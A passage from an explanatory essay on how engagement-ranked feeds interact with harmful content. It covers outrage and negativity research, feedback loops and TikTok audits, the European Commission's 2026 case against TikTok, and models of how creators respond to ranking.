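The role of curiosity has some experimental support. In a survey experiment described in ProMarket, toxic posts made people more likely to open the comments. Surprise may work in a similar way. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a study of more than 125,000 true and false news stories on Twitter, in which the false stories spread farther and faster and elicited more surprise, fear and disgust. The study was observational, so some other feature of the false stories may have driven their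 spread.

The threat explanation is that people evolved to notice danger. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a review of research in social psychology, reports that viewers in several countries have stronger physical reactions to negative news than to positive news. The best-known behavioural test comes from Upworthy, a website that showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these experiments and found that each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would add about three clicks per 10,000 views.

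Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy data, later reported that 22% of the experiments in the archive may not have been properly randomised, probably because of a caching fault. Robertson and colleagues reran their analysis without the suspect experiments and got nearly identical results.

The bigger doubt is whether Upworthy, a pioneer of clickbait, is typical. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* combined more than 150,000 headline experiments from 398 news platforms and found no average effect of negative wording, though the effect varied greatly between platforms. Follow-up experiments suggested that negative language can attract readers who want to enjoy themselves but puts off readers who want credible information, because they suspect manipulation. If so, the Upworthy result may reflect the site's audience more than people in general.

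Data on sharing provide stronger evidence for outrage. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites an analysis of Twitter debates in which each word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets. According to *Morality in the anthropocene*, such words also capture attention in laboratory tests. Language about group identity seems to add to the effect of negative language. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* found that headlines with both raised the click rate by 9.9% in the Upworthy data.

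Approval is harder to separate from attention when people share angry posts. Someone who shares a furious post accusing a person of animal cruelty disapproves of the cruelty but probably approves of the post. A ranking system that counts the share will recommend more posts like it, whether or not the accusation is fair.

Ranking formulas often give replies a large weight, so the urge to reply matters, but there is less evidence that harmful posts provoke more replies. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) assume, based on earlier work, that offensive language is an easy way for creators to win reposts with a comment attached, much as moreishness is an easy way to win watch time. However, in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025) found that negative news posts on Facebook got about 13%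 fewer comments than other news posts.

### The borderline curve

In a November 2018 note, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that engagement rises as content gets closer to what Facebook prohibits, even among people who dislike what they see. He said this pattern applied to almost every category of content, including revealing photos that stopped short of nudity and offensive posts that stopped short of hate speech. He repeated the main point on a call with reporters, according to Bloomberg News' *Facebook changes algorithm to reduce viral posts* (2018).

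Zuckerberg argued that stricter rules would not solve the problem, because the pattern appeared wherever Facebook drew the line on what it allowed. Engagement therefore probably rises with sensationalism over a wide range, and it is unlikely that the line itself attracts people. If so, the most engaging permitted posts will be the ones closest to the line, wherever a company draws it.

Zuckerberg proposed reversing this pattern by demoting content that came close to the line between allowed and prohibited content. Packt Hub describes two graphs in his note, one showing engagement rising as content nears the line and the other showing distribution falling. Because demotion is proportional, it reverses the pattern only if it reduces distribution faster than engagement rises. Zuckerberg wrote that the company was focusing mainly on clickbait and misinformation, and that it needed to apply the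 same approach to recommended groups and pages.

Facebook published the two curves without the data behind them. Zuckerberg's note did not give the number of posts, the size of the increase, the actions that counted as engagement or the method for measuring a post's distance from the line. It also left out the survey results on what people disliked.

Zuckerberg did not say which set of posts his curve covered, and this could matter a good deal. Cunningham points out that if a platform already demotes low-quality posts, only the most engaging of them reach users. Anyone who studies only the posts people saw will then find that low quality goes with high engagement, even if the two are unrelated among all available posts.

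The claim still deserves some weight, because a chief executive has little reason to invent an embarrassing fact about the company's main product. But Zuckerberg also compared the pattern to tabloids and cable news, which made it sound more like a problem with people than with Facebook.

### Harmful content has to beat the alternatives

Engagement ranking favours a harmful item only when it holds attention better than whatever else the platform could show. In Ana's table, the fights beat the repair guide because their lead in pull (8) is larger than their deficit in value (7). If their pull were 7 instead of 10, they would drop to third, behind the soup.

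Many kinds of harmful content would fail this test. Crude spam is dull, gore makes many people look away, and stories with death warnings tended to get fewer likes in the fan-fiction archive. Even a gripping conspiracy video competes for attention with football, comedy and messages from friends.

The largest test uses negative news, which is only a rough stand-in for harmful content because it is often accurate and useful. Talaga and colleagues examined 6.1 million Facebook posts from 97 news organisations in six countries. They classified about 12.6% of a typical outlet's posts as negative. These posts got about 15% fewer reactions and also fewer comments, with no clear difference in shares. The gap came mainly from political news, where negative posts got 17% fewer reactions and 18% fewer comments.

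These figures count engagement per post, not per view, so they partly reflect how widely Facebook chose to show each post. They also omit clicks and viewing time, and people may read a report of a plane crash to the end without "liking" it. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) found nearly the opposite for links, with users of Facebook and Twitter 1.91 times more likely to share negative articles from four American and British news sites. So negativity can raise or lower engagement depending on the platform, the audience and the action counted, and the evidence doesn't support a general claim that harmful content is more engaging.

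Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content from sensitive content. Low-quality content, such as clickbait and scams, attracts clicks but disappoints people, and platforms often find that demoting it makes users return more often. Sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse and extreme partisanship, often engages people and keeps them coming back. A company therefore has a selfish reason to clean up low-quality content, but much less of one to clean up sensitive content.

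### What watching reveals

The main defence of engagement ranking is that people watch what they want to watch. Cunningham writes that hard-headed engineers often take this view and regard judgements of quality as paternalistic. Long experiments give them some support, since people with engagement-ranked feeds return more often than people with chronological ones. User surveys don't reliably support critics of engagement ranking either. Platforms have been disappointed to find that users feel fairly positive about content the platforms consider sensitive, and users often rate misinformation as "informative".

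But a user's return shows only that the app is better than nothing for her, not that the ranking is good. In the numerical case above, Ana keeps using the app at a moreishness of 0.75, where her welfare is 1, although she could have had 4.

Time spent is also a poor sign of value in practice. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a study of 86,402 sessions of app use, in which the length of a session predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic it felt. Whether people had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit did predict both. The finding undermines the defence of time spent as a sign of value, but also the criticism that treats every long session as a sign of problematic use. It is roughly what Kleinberg and colleagues' model would predict if some sessions run long because of span and others because of moreishness.

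*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) used surveys, behavioural records and a large live experiment to study items that users were unsure about or merely tolerated. Such items reduced users' trust and satisfaction, even though the system could have counted each one as a success.

The gap between behaviour and stated preference is hard to measure. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gave young adults one minute with a mock feed of eight posts, then asked them to divide ten coins among the posts according to what they would want in an ideal feed. The researchers recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave it one coin or less. An even split would be 1.25 coins per post, so giving a post one coin is weak evidence that someone didn't want it. Researchers have also found gaps on real feeds, including on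 X.

The critics' case also rests on a moral judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users' deliberate preferences are their real ones. That seems right for someone who scrolls until three in the morning and regrets it, but less obviously so for someone who plans to watch documentaries and is happier watching pranks. The revealed-preference defence is most convincing when people choose deliberately, by searching for a video or subscribing to a channel, and least convincing when the next video starts by itself.

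Even at its best, the defence covers only the viewer, because watch time contains no information about harm to anyone else.

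## How feeds come to repeat harmful material

When someone watches a video for a long time, the recommender logs this as a sign of interest and uses the log to choose the next batch of videos, so a viewer who lingers on one video is shown more like it. This feedback loop matters most for material that does harm through repetition, because watching two sad videos can lead to a feed made up mostly of sad videos.

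### Four rounds of the loop

Suppose Ana's app shows videos in batches of 20, and two videos in the first batch (10%) are about heartbreak and loneliness. Ana is having a bad week, and she watches each sad video for 30 seconds and each of the others for 10. After every batch, the app estimates her taste for sad videos as the share of her viewing time she spent on them, and gives them the same share of the next batch.

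| Round | Sad videos shown | Seconds on sad videos | Seconds on other videos | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| 2 | 5 | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| 4 | 15 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The fifth batch would contain 18 sad videos. Ana's taste never changed, since in every round she watched each sad video three times as long as each of the others. The app's estimate of her taste changed because it did not account for how many sad videos the app had shown her. The loop would look like a success to the company, because viewing time per batch would rise from 240 seconds to 500.

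A more accurate app wouldn't necessarily give Ana a better feed. If it divided viewing time by the number of videos, it would correctly calculate that she watches sad videos for an average of 30 seconds and others for 10. If it then ranked videos only by expected watch time, it could fill the entire second batch with sad ones.

Write s for the current share of sad videos and m for how many times as long Ana watches them. The rule in the table is then:

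next share = m·s / (1 + (m − 1)·s)

Any m above 1 pushes the share of sad videos towards 100%. If m equals 1, the share stays the same. So if Ana cheered up after round four and watched every video for the same length of time, 90% of her feed would still be sad videos. To lower that share, she would have to watch sad videos for less time than the others.

Diversification changes how the share of sad videos grows. Suppose the app fills half of each batch according to its estimate and the other half at random from a general pool in which 10% of videos are sad. The share over five batches is now 10%, 17.5%, 24%, 30% and 33%, and it eventually levels off at about 37%. A strict cap of five sad videos per batch would hold the share at 25%. But the app's estimate would still climb to 50%, so if somebody then removed the cap, half of the next batch would be sad.

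### Whether a loop settles or runs away

A feedback loop can also change the user's interests. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) uses "filter bubble" for a system narrowing what it shows, and "echo chamber" for a user's interest growing or shrinking with repeated exposure.

To isolate the second effect, they imagine a system that shows the same item, or the same category of item, forever. Let μₜ be the user's interest after t showings, with positive numbers for liking and negative ones for dislike. In the simplest version of their model:

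μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)·μₜ + b

Here b is a constant push from each showing, and k determines how existing interest affects its own growth. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k, as it might for someone who gets bored. If k is above 0, interest reinforces itself and grows exponentially, unless it starts at exactly −b/k. If k is below −2, interest swings back and forth ever more widely.

Two hypothetical users both start with an interest of 1. The first has k = −0.5 and b = 1, and the second has k = 0.5 and b = 0. After one showing, both have an interest of 1.5, so a researcher running a short experiment could easily mistake one user for the other. After four showings, their interests are 1.94 and 5.06, and after ten they are 2.00 and 57.7.

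Jiang and colleagues also prove results for interests that move partly at random. They first prove that, under mild conditions, an interest will at some point stray arbitrarily far from where it started if the system never stops showing the item. The change need not be permanent, because the theorem also applies to an interest that keeps returning to normal, provided the random shocks have no upper limit. They then prove that, under stricter conditions, the user ends up loving or hating the item without limit. This second theorem requires that each step has a maximum size and that an interest which is already extreme gets, on average, a steady push further out.

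A recommender's design affects how quickly a user's interests become extreme. In one simulation, five recommenders each showed a simulated user five items at a time from a set of 100, over 5,000 steps. A click moved her interest in an item by a small fixed amount, and a showing without a click moved it the other way. Four of the recommenders soon narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest. The fifth, which picked at random, also drove interests to extremes, but far more slowly. Adding a little randomness to a recommender with perfect information about the user's interests made the drift worse, because it turned up items with an even stronger pull. Adding more randomness slowed the drift.

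The most effective remedy was to keep exploring while the pool of items grew at least in proportion to time, so that no item had to be repeated endlessly. TikTok's pool of videos is growing, but if Ana is interested in sadness as a theme, a thousand new sad videos are equivalent to repeated showings of the same item.

The simulated user has runaway interests by design, so the simulation can't show that real people have them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that how real people's interests change is usually unknown. They cite a study of film ratings in which both the films recommended to users and the films they watched became less varied over time. This could be because users' interests narrowed or because the system narrowed what it recommended. In a paper on "preference amplification", cited in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), Kalimeris and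 colleagues model both processes together, with users drifting towards what they see and the system adapting to the drift.

### Tests with automated accounts

Researchers can test the recommendation system's part in the feedback loop with automated accounts, or sock puppets. Software opens an account, scrolls through the feed and reacts to chosen topics by fixed rules. The account has no tastes that could change, so if its feed fills up with one topic, the most likely reason is that the system has changed its estimate of the account's interests.

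TikTok's feed shifts quickly toward topics a user engages with. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), Baumann, Arora and colleagues ran 42 accounts in the summer of 2024, most for about a week and 3,000 videos. Each account liked and rewatched videos on its assigned topic, followed their creators, and quickly scrolled past everything else. The feed began showing more of the assigned topic after an average of 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites an estimate that the median user watches about 90 videos a day, so the shift could begin within two days.

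But the feedback loop didn't keep getting stronger. On-topic videos made up 67% of the videos shown to the gaming accounts and 52% of those shown to the food accounts. In the gaming feeds, the chance that the next video would be about gaming was 68% after a gaming video and 67% after any other video. That looks more like a fixed mixture than a feed in which each gaming video makes another more likely, and it resembles Ana's diversified feed more than her original one.

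Gaming and cookery videos are mostly harmless. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (*Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, 2026) tested mental-health videos instead. In January 2026 they ran 30 new accounts for seven days, at 40 videos a day. On the first day, half of the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and half for phrases such as "depression help", and each account watched 14 of the results. After that, some accounts lingered on mental-health videos, some skipped them, and some watched every video for six to eight seconds.

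| Behaviour after the search | Mental-health videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Lingers on them | about 45% |
| Watches everything equally | 16–20% |
| Skips them | 11–13% |

The accounts never liked or followed anything, so viewing time alone was enough to produce the difference. The share rose for several days among the accounts that lingered, then levelled off. Equal viewing brought the share down sharply on the second day, a better outcome than the rule in Ana's app produces.

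The wording of the search had little effect on how many mental-health videos appeared. Accounts that had searched for help and then lingered on videos got more supportive ones, but potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm, kept appearing. Jamie and colleagues also argue that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed, because the topic never disappeared from any group's feed. This is harder to establish because every account had searched, so there was no comparison group of ordinary new accounts that hadn't.

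### Getting out again

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested whether a user can reverse the process. Working in TikTok's phone app, they found a way to copy an account's viewing history onto new accounts, so they could start several accounts with the same history and have each behave differently.

Accounts that searched for a topic and watched it for 200 videos ended up with feeds that were 45% cooking, 45% sports betting or 38% fitness, depending on the topic. Accounts that skipped everything saw 8.5% cooking, 1.5% sports betting and 1.5% fitness. In a first test, the researchers ran copies of a cooking account for another 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16% for copies that skipped it, and 4.75% for copies that pressed "Not Interested". That last share was statistically indistinguishable from the share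 in a feed with no history.

The researchers then repeated the comparison five times for each topic. Pressing the button was more effective than skipping in ten of the fifteen runs and about equally effective in the other five. The accounts that pressed it had watched each video first, so pressing it outweighed a long view. However, TikTok puts the button in the share menu or behind a long press, where many users may never find it.

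The improvement was often fragile. In 11 of 15 runs, when an account that had been skipping a topic started watching it again, the topic's share of the feed rose significantly above its share for a twin account that kept skipping. The same happened in five of 15 runs with accounts that had used the button. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, which is a fair description for someone trying to give up betting videos, but not for someone who has decided that they like cooking again, because a feed is supposed to respond to that change.

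### Harm without a loop, and the limits of robots

Feeds can show harmful videos without a feedback loop. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) set up 36 accounts in France, Italy and Sweden, with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40. The accounts scrolled past each video after a second or less, yet the researchers classed between 23% and 49% of the videos as harmful, depending on the country and age.

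Those figures depend on a broad definition of harm with 13 categories, the largest of which was sexually suggestive content. An AI model labelled the content and agreed only moderately with native speakers (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the accounts searched for harmful terms, 35–56% of the results were harmful, but the share of harmful content in the feed returned to its earlier level once they resumed scrolling. Searching may therefore start a loop only when combined with actual viewing.

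Test results also differ on whether younger users are more exposed to harmful content. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* cites a comparison of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in which accounts registered as 13-year-olds encountered harmful content sooner and more often than older accounts. When Saffari and Pierri's test accounts scrolled passively, the 13-year-old accounts in Italy and Sweden saw considerably less harmful content than the 19-year-old accounts.

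Disagreements like this are common, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that the results of such audits reproduce poorly and go out of date quickly. Part of the problem is that the test accounts don't behave like real people, who get bored, have several interests at once and find new ones. Baumann and colleagues' accounts liked every on-topic video they met, and Jamie and colleagues' accounts watched even unwanted videos for about seven seconds. Baumann and colleagues also couldn't run accounts without an interest for comparison, because TikTok detected and removed them.

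Data from real users suggest a weaker effect. *AutoLike* (2025) cites an analysis in which 30–50% of the videos TikTok showed people were personalised. It also cites a survey of 78 TikTok users at an Italian eating-disorder centre for children and adolescents, in which 43% said the app had shown them unsolicited content promoting eating disorders as a lifestyle. These patients are not typical users, but repetition is most dangerous for people like them.

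For such people, tests with automated accounts may not overstate how much a feed repeats harmful material. In the feed of a 16-year-old whose account TikTok reviewed after his death, 73% of videos had themes of sadness or personal struggle, a higher share than the average for any group of accounts above. He was also in a control group that did not receive TikTok's changes meant to break up repetition.

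### The European Commission's case against TikTok

In preliminary findings on November 6, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, accused TikTok of breaching the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission calls the result a rabbit hole and considers it harmful when the videos concern subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

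TikTok's feed repeats sensitive subjects through the same mechanism that gave gaming accounts more gaming videos, so the EU's case rests on what TikTok did about those subjects. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026), officials explain that they deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" clips. Removing individual videos would not address the harm caused by repetition.

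The first allegation is that TikTok failed to assess the risk properly. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined the company's 2025 risk report. In it, TikTok recognises that repeated exposure to "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when each video is allowed. But it rated this risk only as part of a category that also includes dangerous challenges and extended use. It rated the category medium-high before safeguards and medium after them, and gave little information about what users see after a first video on a sensitive theme.

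The second allegation is that the safeguards don't work. TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, is meant to avoid long runs of similar videos. Isola points out that TikTok supported its lower risk rating partly with figures for removed videos, although dispersion deals with videos that TikTok leaves up. Those figures therefore can't show whether dispersion works. Officials told Martin that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that "not interested" stops working after a while. According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission attributes this to the ranking, which gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's request for fewer videos of some kind.

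Kaplan and colleagues' results seem to conflict with that last claim, since the button cut cooking videos to almost nothing even after long views. Both could be right, because their accounts pressed the button on every on-topic video across 200 videos, whereas a person might press it twice and then linger on another diet video a week later. The Commission says it analysed about 20,000 videos and TikTok's internal documents, but it keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. Until it publishes more, outsiders can't tell how it reached its conclusion.

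TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Chan, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, 2026). It can now inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the final decision goes against TikTok, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. AsiaOne expects any fine next year at the earliest (*EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects*, 2026). The Commission's February findings against TikTok mainly concerned features such as infinite scroll and autoplay (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission is separately investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

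The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act would forbid TikTok and other platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals.

Dropping viewing time would remove the signal that drove the loop in Ana's app and in Jamie and colleagues' test. Some loops would remain, because the system also responds to likes and follows by showing more of the same. But people like only a small fraction of what they watch, so a loop based on likes alone would probably develop more slowly, and Ana could stare at a sad video without prompting the app to show her another.

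## How creators respond to engagement ranking

An app can fill a user's feed with sad videos only if people keep making them. Creators can see how many views, likes and replies each video gets, and many depend on those numbers for income or status, so when a platform changes what it rewards, creators change what they make. This affects everyone who uses the platform, including people who never linger on harmful material.

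### A game of quality and tricks

Immorlica and colleagues model this as a game between creators. Each creator makes one video and decides how much effort to put into quality (x), which viewers value, and how much into tricks (y), such as a misleading thumbnail or an inflammatory tone, which viewers dislike. In the simplest version:

- Engagement is x + y.
- The viewer's utility is x − y/t + b.
- The creator's cost is x + γy.

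Here t is the viewer's tolerance for tricks, and b is how much better a video made with no effort is than doing something else. The effort tricks require, γ, lies between 0 and 1, so tricks are the easier way to raise engagement. For example, a creator can make a post sound outraged in a minute but may need a day to check its facts.

The platform picks the video with the highest engagement, but skips any video with negative utility because the viewer would refuse to watch it. The winning creator earns 1, so each creator's payoff is:

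(chance of winning) − x − γy

The same framework covers Kleinberg and colleagues' model of viewing sessions, with span as the quality and moreishness as the trick.

Suppose two creators compete for Ana's attention, with t = 1 and b = 0. Ana accepts a video only if it has at least as much quality as tricks. The easiest way to reach any given level of engagement is to use equal amounts of each. A creator who wants to add more tricks has to add more quality too, or Ana will leave. Quality and tricks therefore rise together, and good videos end up with clickbait thumbnails.

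If one creator always made the same video, the other could make a slightly more engaging one and win the whole prize, so in equilibrium both vary their effort unpredictably. With γ = 0.5, a video with quality x and tricks x costs 1.5x. If the rival picks x at random between 0 and 2/3, the chance of winning is also 1.5x. A creator therefore breaks even at any level of effort in that range, and neither can gain by changing strategy.

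Ana sees the better of the two videos, and its quality averages two-thirds of the highest level anyone makes.

| Cost of tricks (γ) | Highest quality made | Average quality Ana sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all viewers have the same tolerance for tricks that raise engagement, average quality falls as those tricks take more effort. Creators still need the tricks to win, so they put less effort into quality. The researchers suggest that publishing a ranking formula, as X has done, could improve quality because creators would waste less effort working out how to game it.

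That advice needs some caution, because a video's quality is not the same as what Ana gets out of it. In every row of the table, the tricks cancel out the quality and her utility is zero. If the app ranked by quality alone, creators would use no tricks and her average utility would be 0.67.

Suppose that b = 0.5, so the viewer gets some value even from a video made with no effort. Random recommendations would give her a utility of 0.5, since creators would have no reason to make any effort. Engagement ranking would give her 0 if tricks took no effort. Making tricks harder by raising γ to 0.5 would cut average quality from 0.67 to 0.28 but raise her utility from 0 to about 0.01.

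Engagement ranking can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. This can happen when viewers differ widely in their tolerance for tricks, because each creator can then realistically attract only one group and invests less for the smaller audience. A short test would probably miss the effect, since it would compare the two rankings on videos that already exist. When all viewers have the same tolerance, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking.

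Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between quality and tricks in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who rated tweets from their own feeds. They measured tricks by how angry a tweet's author seemed, and quality by the number of likes. The two were weakly correlated, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But likes are an awkward measure of quality, because the same pattern would appear if people simply liked angry tweets.

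### Paying for views or for satisfaction

Creators in this game earn a fixed amount each time their content is shown, so engagement matters to them only because it determines whose content is shown. Other models change what creators earn and reach very different results.

*How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) models creators who choose what kind of content to make. The platform shows each user the K most relevant items, and the user picks one, partly for reasons the platform can't predict. If creators earn in proportion to the user's satisfaction, total user satisfaction under competition is always at least half of the best achievable total. The guarantee improves as the platform shows more items or as users' choices become less predictable. In one set of simulations where the platform showed five items, the best achievable total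 was at most 1.42 times the actual total, below the theoretical limit of 1.84.

If creators earn the same amount for every view, the loss of value to viewers may have no limit. Suppose a plumber can make either generic clips, which would reach 100 casual viewers and give each 0.1 units of value, or repair guides, which would reach 40 people and give each a full unit. The plumber would earn more from the clips, although they would create only 10 units of value and the guides would create 40. The plumber would still make the clips if they were worth only 0.01 units to each viewer.

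Yao and colleagues present their result as a defence of rewarding engagement, but their model treats engagement and satisfaction as the same thing and doesn't let creators use tricks. The result supports rewarding creators for what viewers value, which is not necessarily what viewers watch longest. Rewarding measured engagement would not help viewers in the game of quality and tricks, because tricks would still be the easiest way to increase it.

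In *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024) also define engagement as the match between content and taste. They prove that in equilibrium each producer concentrates on a single feature, one of the hidden dimensions of taste that software extracts from ratings. Different producers tend to choose different features. In their simulations, when the platform served content more randomly, producers made more similar content and users were worse off.

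The source of the randomness may explain why this seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that randomness helps. In their work, it comes from users, who know things about their own moods that the platform doesn't. Acharya and colleagues add randomness to the platform's choice, which sends people content that suits them less well.

The reassuring results about variety and limited losses therefore depend on rewarding creators for users' real satisfaction. The finding that creators use tricks holds under either kind of reward, but it requires a gap between engagement and satisfaction. Yao and colleagues say that, in practice, platforms more often reward established creators for engagement and new ones for exposure.

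### What feedback teaches

Attention leads people to post more, even if nobody pays them. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users in which Twitter showed the posts of a random group more prominently for two weeks. Each additional like, reply or retweet led the average user to spend about 8.4 more seconds on the platform over the following two weeks, and the most responsive 1% to spend more than two additional minutes. Users also posted more. Srinivasan (2023) found a larger response on Reddit and TikTok, where people more than doubled their rate of posting for a month after a post went viral.

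These studies measured how much people posted but not whether they became more hostile. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained software to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users. Users whose outraged tweets got twice the usual number of likes and shares expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day.

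The effect is small, but it may add up over months of posting. It was weaker among people with a long history on Twitter, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers rewarded. The Twitter data can't fully rule out other causes, although the result held after the researchers adjusted for events on particular days. Two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter also found that rewarding outrage increased it. Feedback on negative tweets in general had a less consistent effect, and no effect in the less political of the two samples.

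People also copy those around them. Brady and colleagues found that users in networks where outrage was common expressed more of it, regardless of their own politics, and responded less to likes. Similarly, people post fewer toxic comments when a browser extension hides other people's. Outrage isn't always harmful, since it can help punish wrongdoing.

The best evidence on misleading content comes from *The Attention–Information Tradeoff* (Serra-Garcia, 2025), an experiment in which 149 freelance writers summarised research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. One group could earn a $5 bonus if a reader of their summary answered questions about the research correctly, another if a reader chose to read more, and a third if a reader thought the summary would be among the most shared.

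Writers who had an incentive to attract attention when summarizing research included a smaller amount of accurate information, but they didn't make more false statements. They filled the space with new material, often to make the research seem relevant to readers, and more than doubled their use of exclamation and question marks. People who read only these summaries scored 6–7 percentage points lower on a knowledge test. The share of readers who clicked for details rose from 20% to 24–25%, and what they learned made up for most of the overall loss in knowledge. The majority who didn't click were more likely to think a study's sample represented the US population. The writers knew they were taking part in research, which may have made them more careful than usual.

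Even without a bonus, social media users have an incentive to post attention-grabbing content. Ceylan and Wood (2026) report in *From Likes to Trusts* that users quickly learn that such posts win likes even when they are inaccurate.

People can also learn good habits from feedback. *The Language of Approval* (2025) cites research finding that Reddit users who received many upvotes or an award later wrote posts that others liked better than the ones they would otherwise have written. Whether that improves a community depends on what its members approve of. When Weibo, a Chinese social network, paid users to correct misinformation, the quality of their corrections was only weakly related to engagement, according to *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026). The corrections with the most engagement also attracted more toxic comments.

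Some creators may want hostile reactions. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) models toxic users and finds that those who enjoy hostile reactions produce more toxic content than those who are discouraged by them. A ranking formula that rewards all replies, including hostile ones, would also give such creators a larger audience.

Concern for reputation can discourage creators from chasing engagement. In *Bringing Bourdieu to a Content Farm*, Mears draws on interviews with 60 creators of lucrative videos designed to go viral, and argues that wide reach tends to go with low status. A doctor or journalist who depends on colleagues' respect may therefore turn down an audience that a content farm would accept.

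Creators also learn from their audience's reactions, and this effect is hard to separate from that of ranking. A study of seven platforms, described by ScienceBlog, found that links to lower-quality news got more likes and reshares than higher-quality links from the same account. This was true even on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so creators there could learn to post worse links from audience reactions alone. Engagement ranking probably strengthens the effect, because it shows posts that do well to more people, which brings them more likes.

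### Does ranking select for misinformation?

In the HKS Misinformation Review commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that engagement ranking gradually changes the supply of information available to everyone, because it rewards some messages and people learn from it what spreads. Clementson calls this a selection environment.

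Clementson's argument starts from experiments that seem to disagree. Changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months, while a later experiment found that X's ranked feed shifted some opinions. Clementson points out that even if ranked feeds don't persuade the people who see them, they could still do serious damage by changing what others post.

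In a typical feed experiment, the treatment and control groups see posts from the same pool. If years of engagement ranking have led creators to fill that pool with misinformation, both groups will see the effects, and comparing them won't reveal the change.

But the fact that an experiment could have missed a damaging effect doesn't show that the effect exists. Clementson proposes that ranking changes the supply of misinformation, and proving this would require different evidence, such as an experiment that randomly varies creators' rewards and checks the accuracy of their posts for many months. Brady and colleagues measured outrage rather than accuracy, and Serra-Garcia measured accuracy in a single writing job. Both results fit Clementson's theory, but neither shows how much misinformation ranking has added to any platform.

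Engagement data can also mislead researchers about whether readers prefer false stories, because publishers choose when to run them. *The distorting effects of producer strategies* (Stewart, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) models publishers that want to spread false stories. The most successful publishers in the model run more false stories when engagement is high, and more true ones when it drops, to win readers back.

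Suppose such a site publishes ten stories a week. In a good week, readers engage with 80% of its stories, and eight of the ten are false. In a bad week, they engage with 20%, and only two are false. Across both weeks, readers engage with 68% of the false stories and 32% of the true ones. They seem to prefer falsehoods, although within each week they engage with true and false stories at the same rate. In the model, this pattern can appear even when readers prefer the truth, provided they are somewhat inattentive.

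Stewart and colleagues compared Facebook engagement with accuracy ratings for 1,000 headlines. Among headlines from 20 misinformation sites, those rated less accurate got more engagement, while among headlines from 20 mainstream sites, they got less. Yet in surveys, people strongly preferred to share news they thought was accurate, including Twitter users who had shared links to misinformation sites.

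These results fit the model, but they don't show that the sites time their false stories in this way. The false headlines may just have been more exciting, or the sites' Facebook followers may have had different tastes from the people surveyed. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that publishers always learn what to publish from their audience.

### When extra versions cost almost nothing

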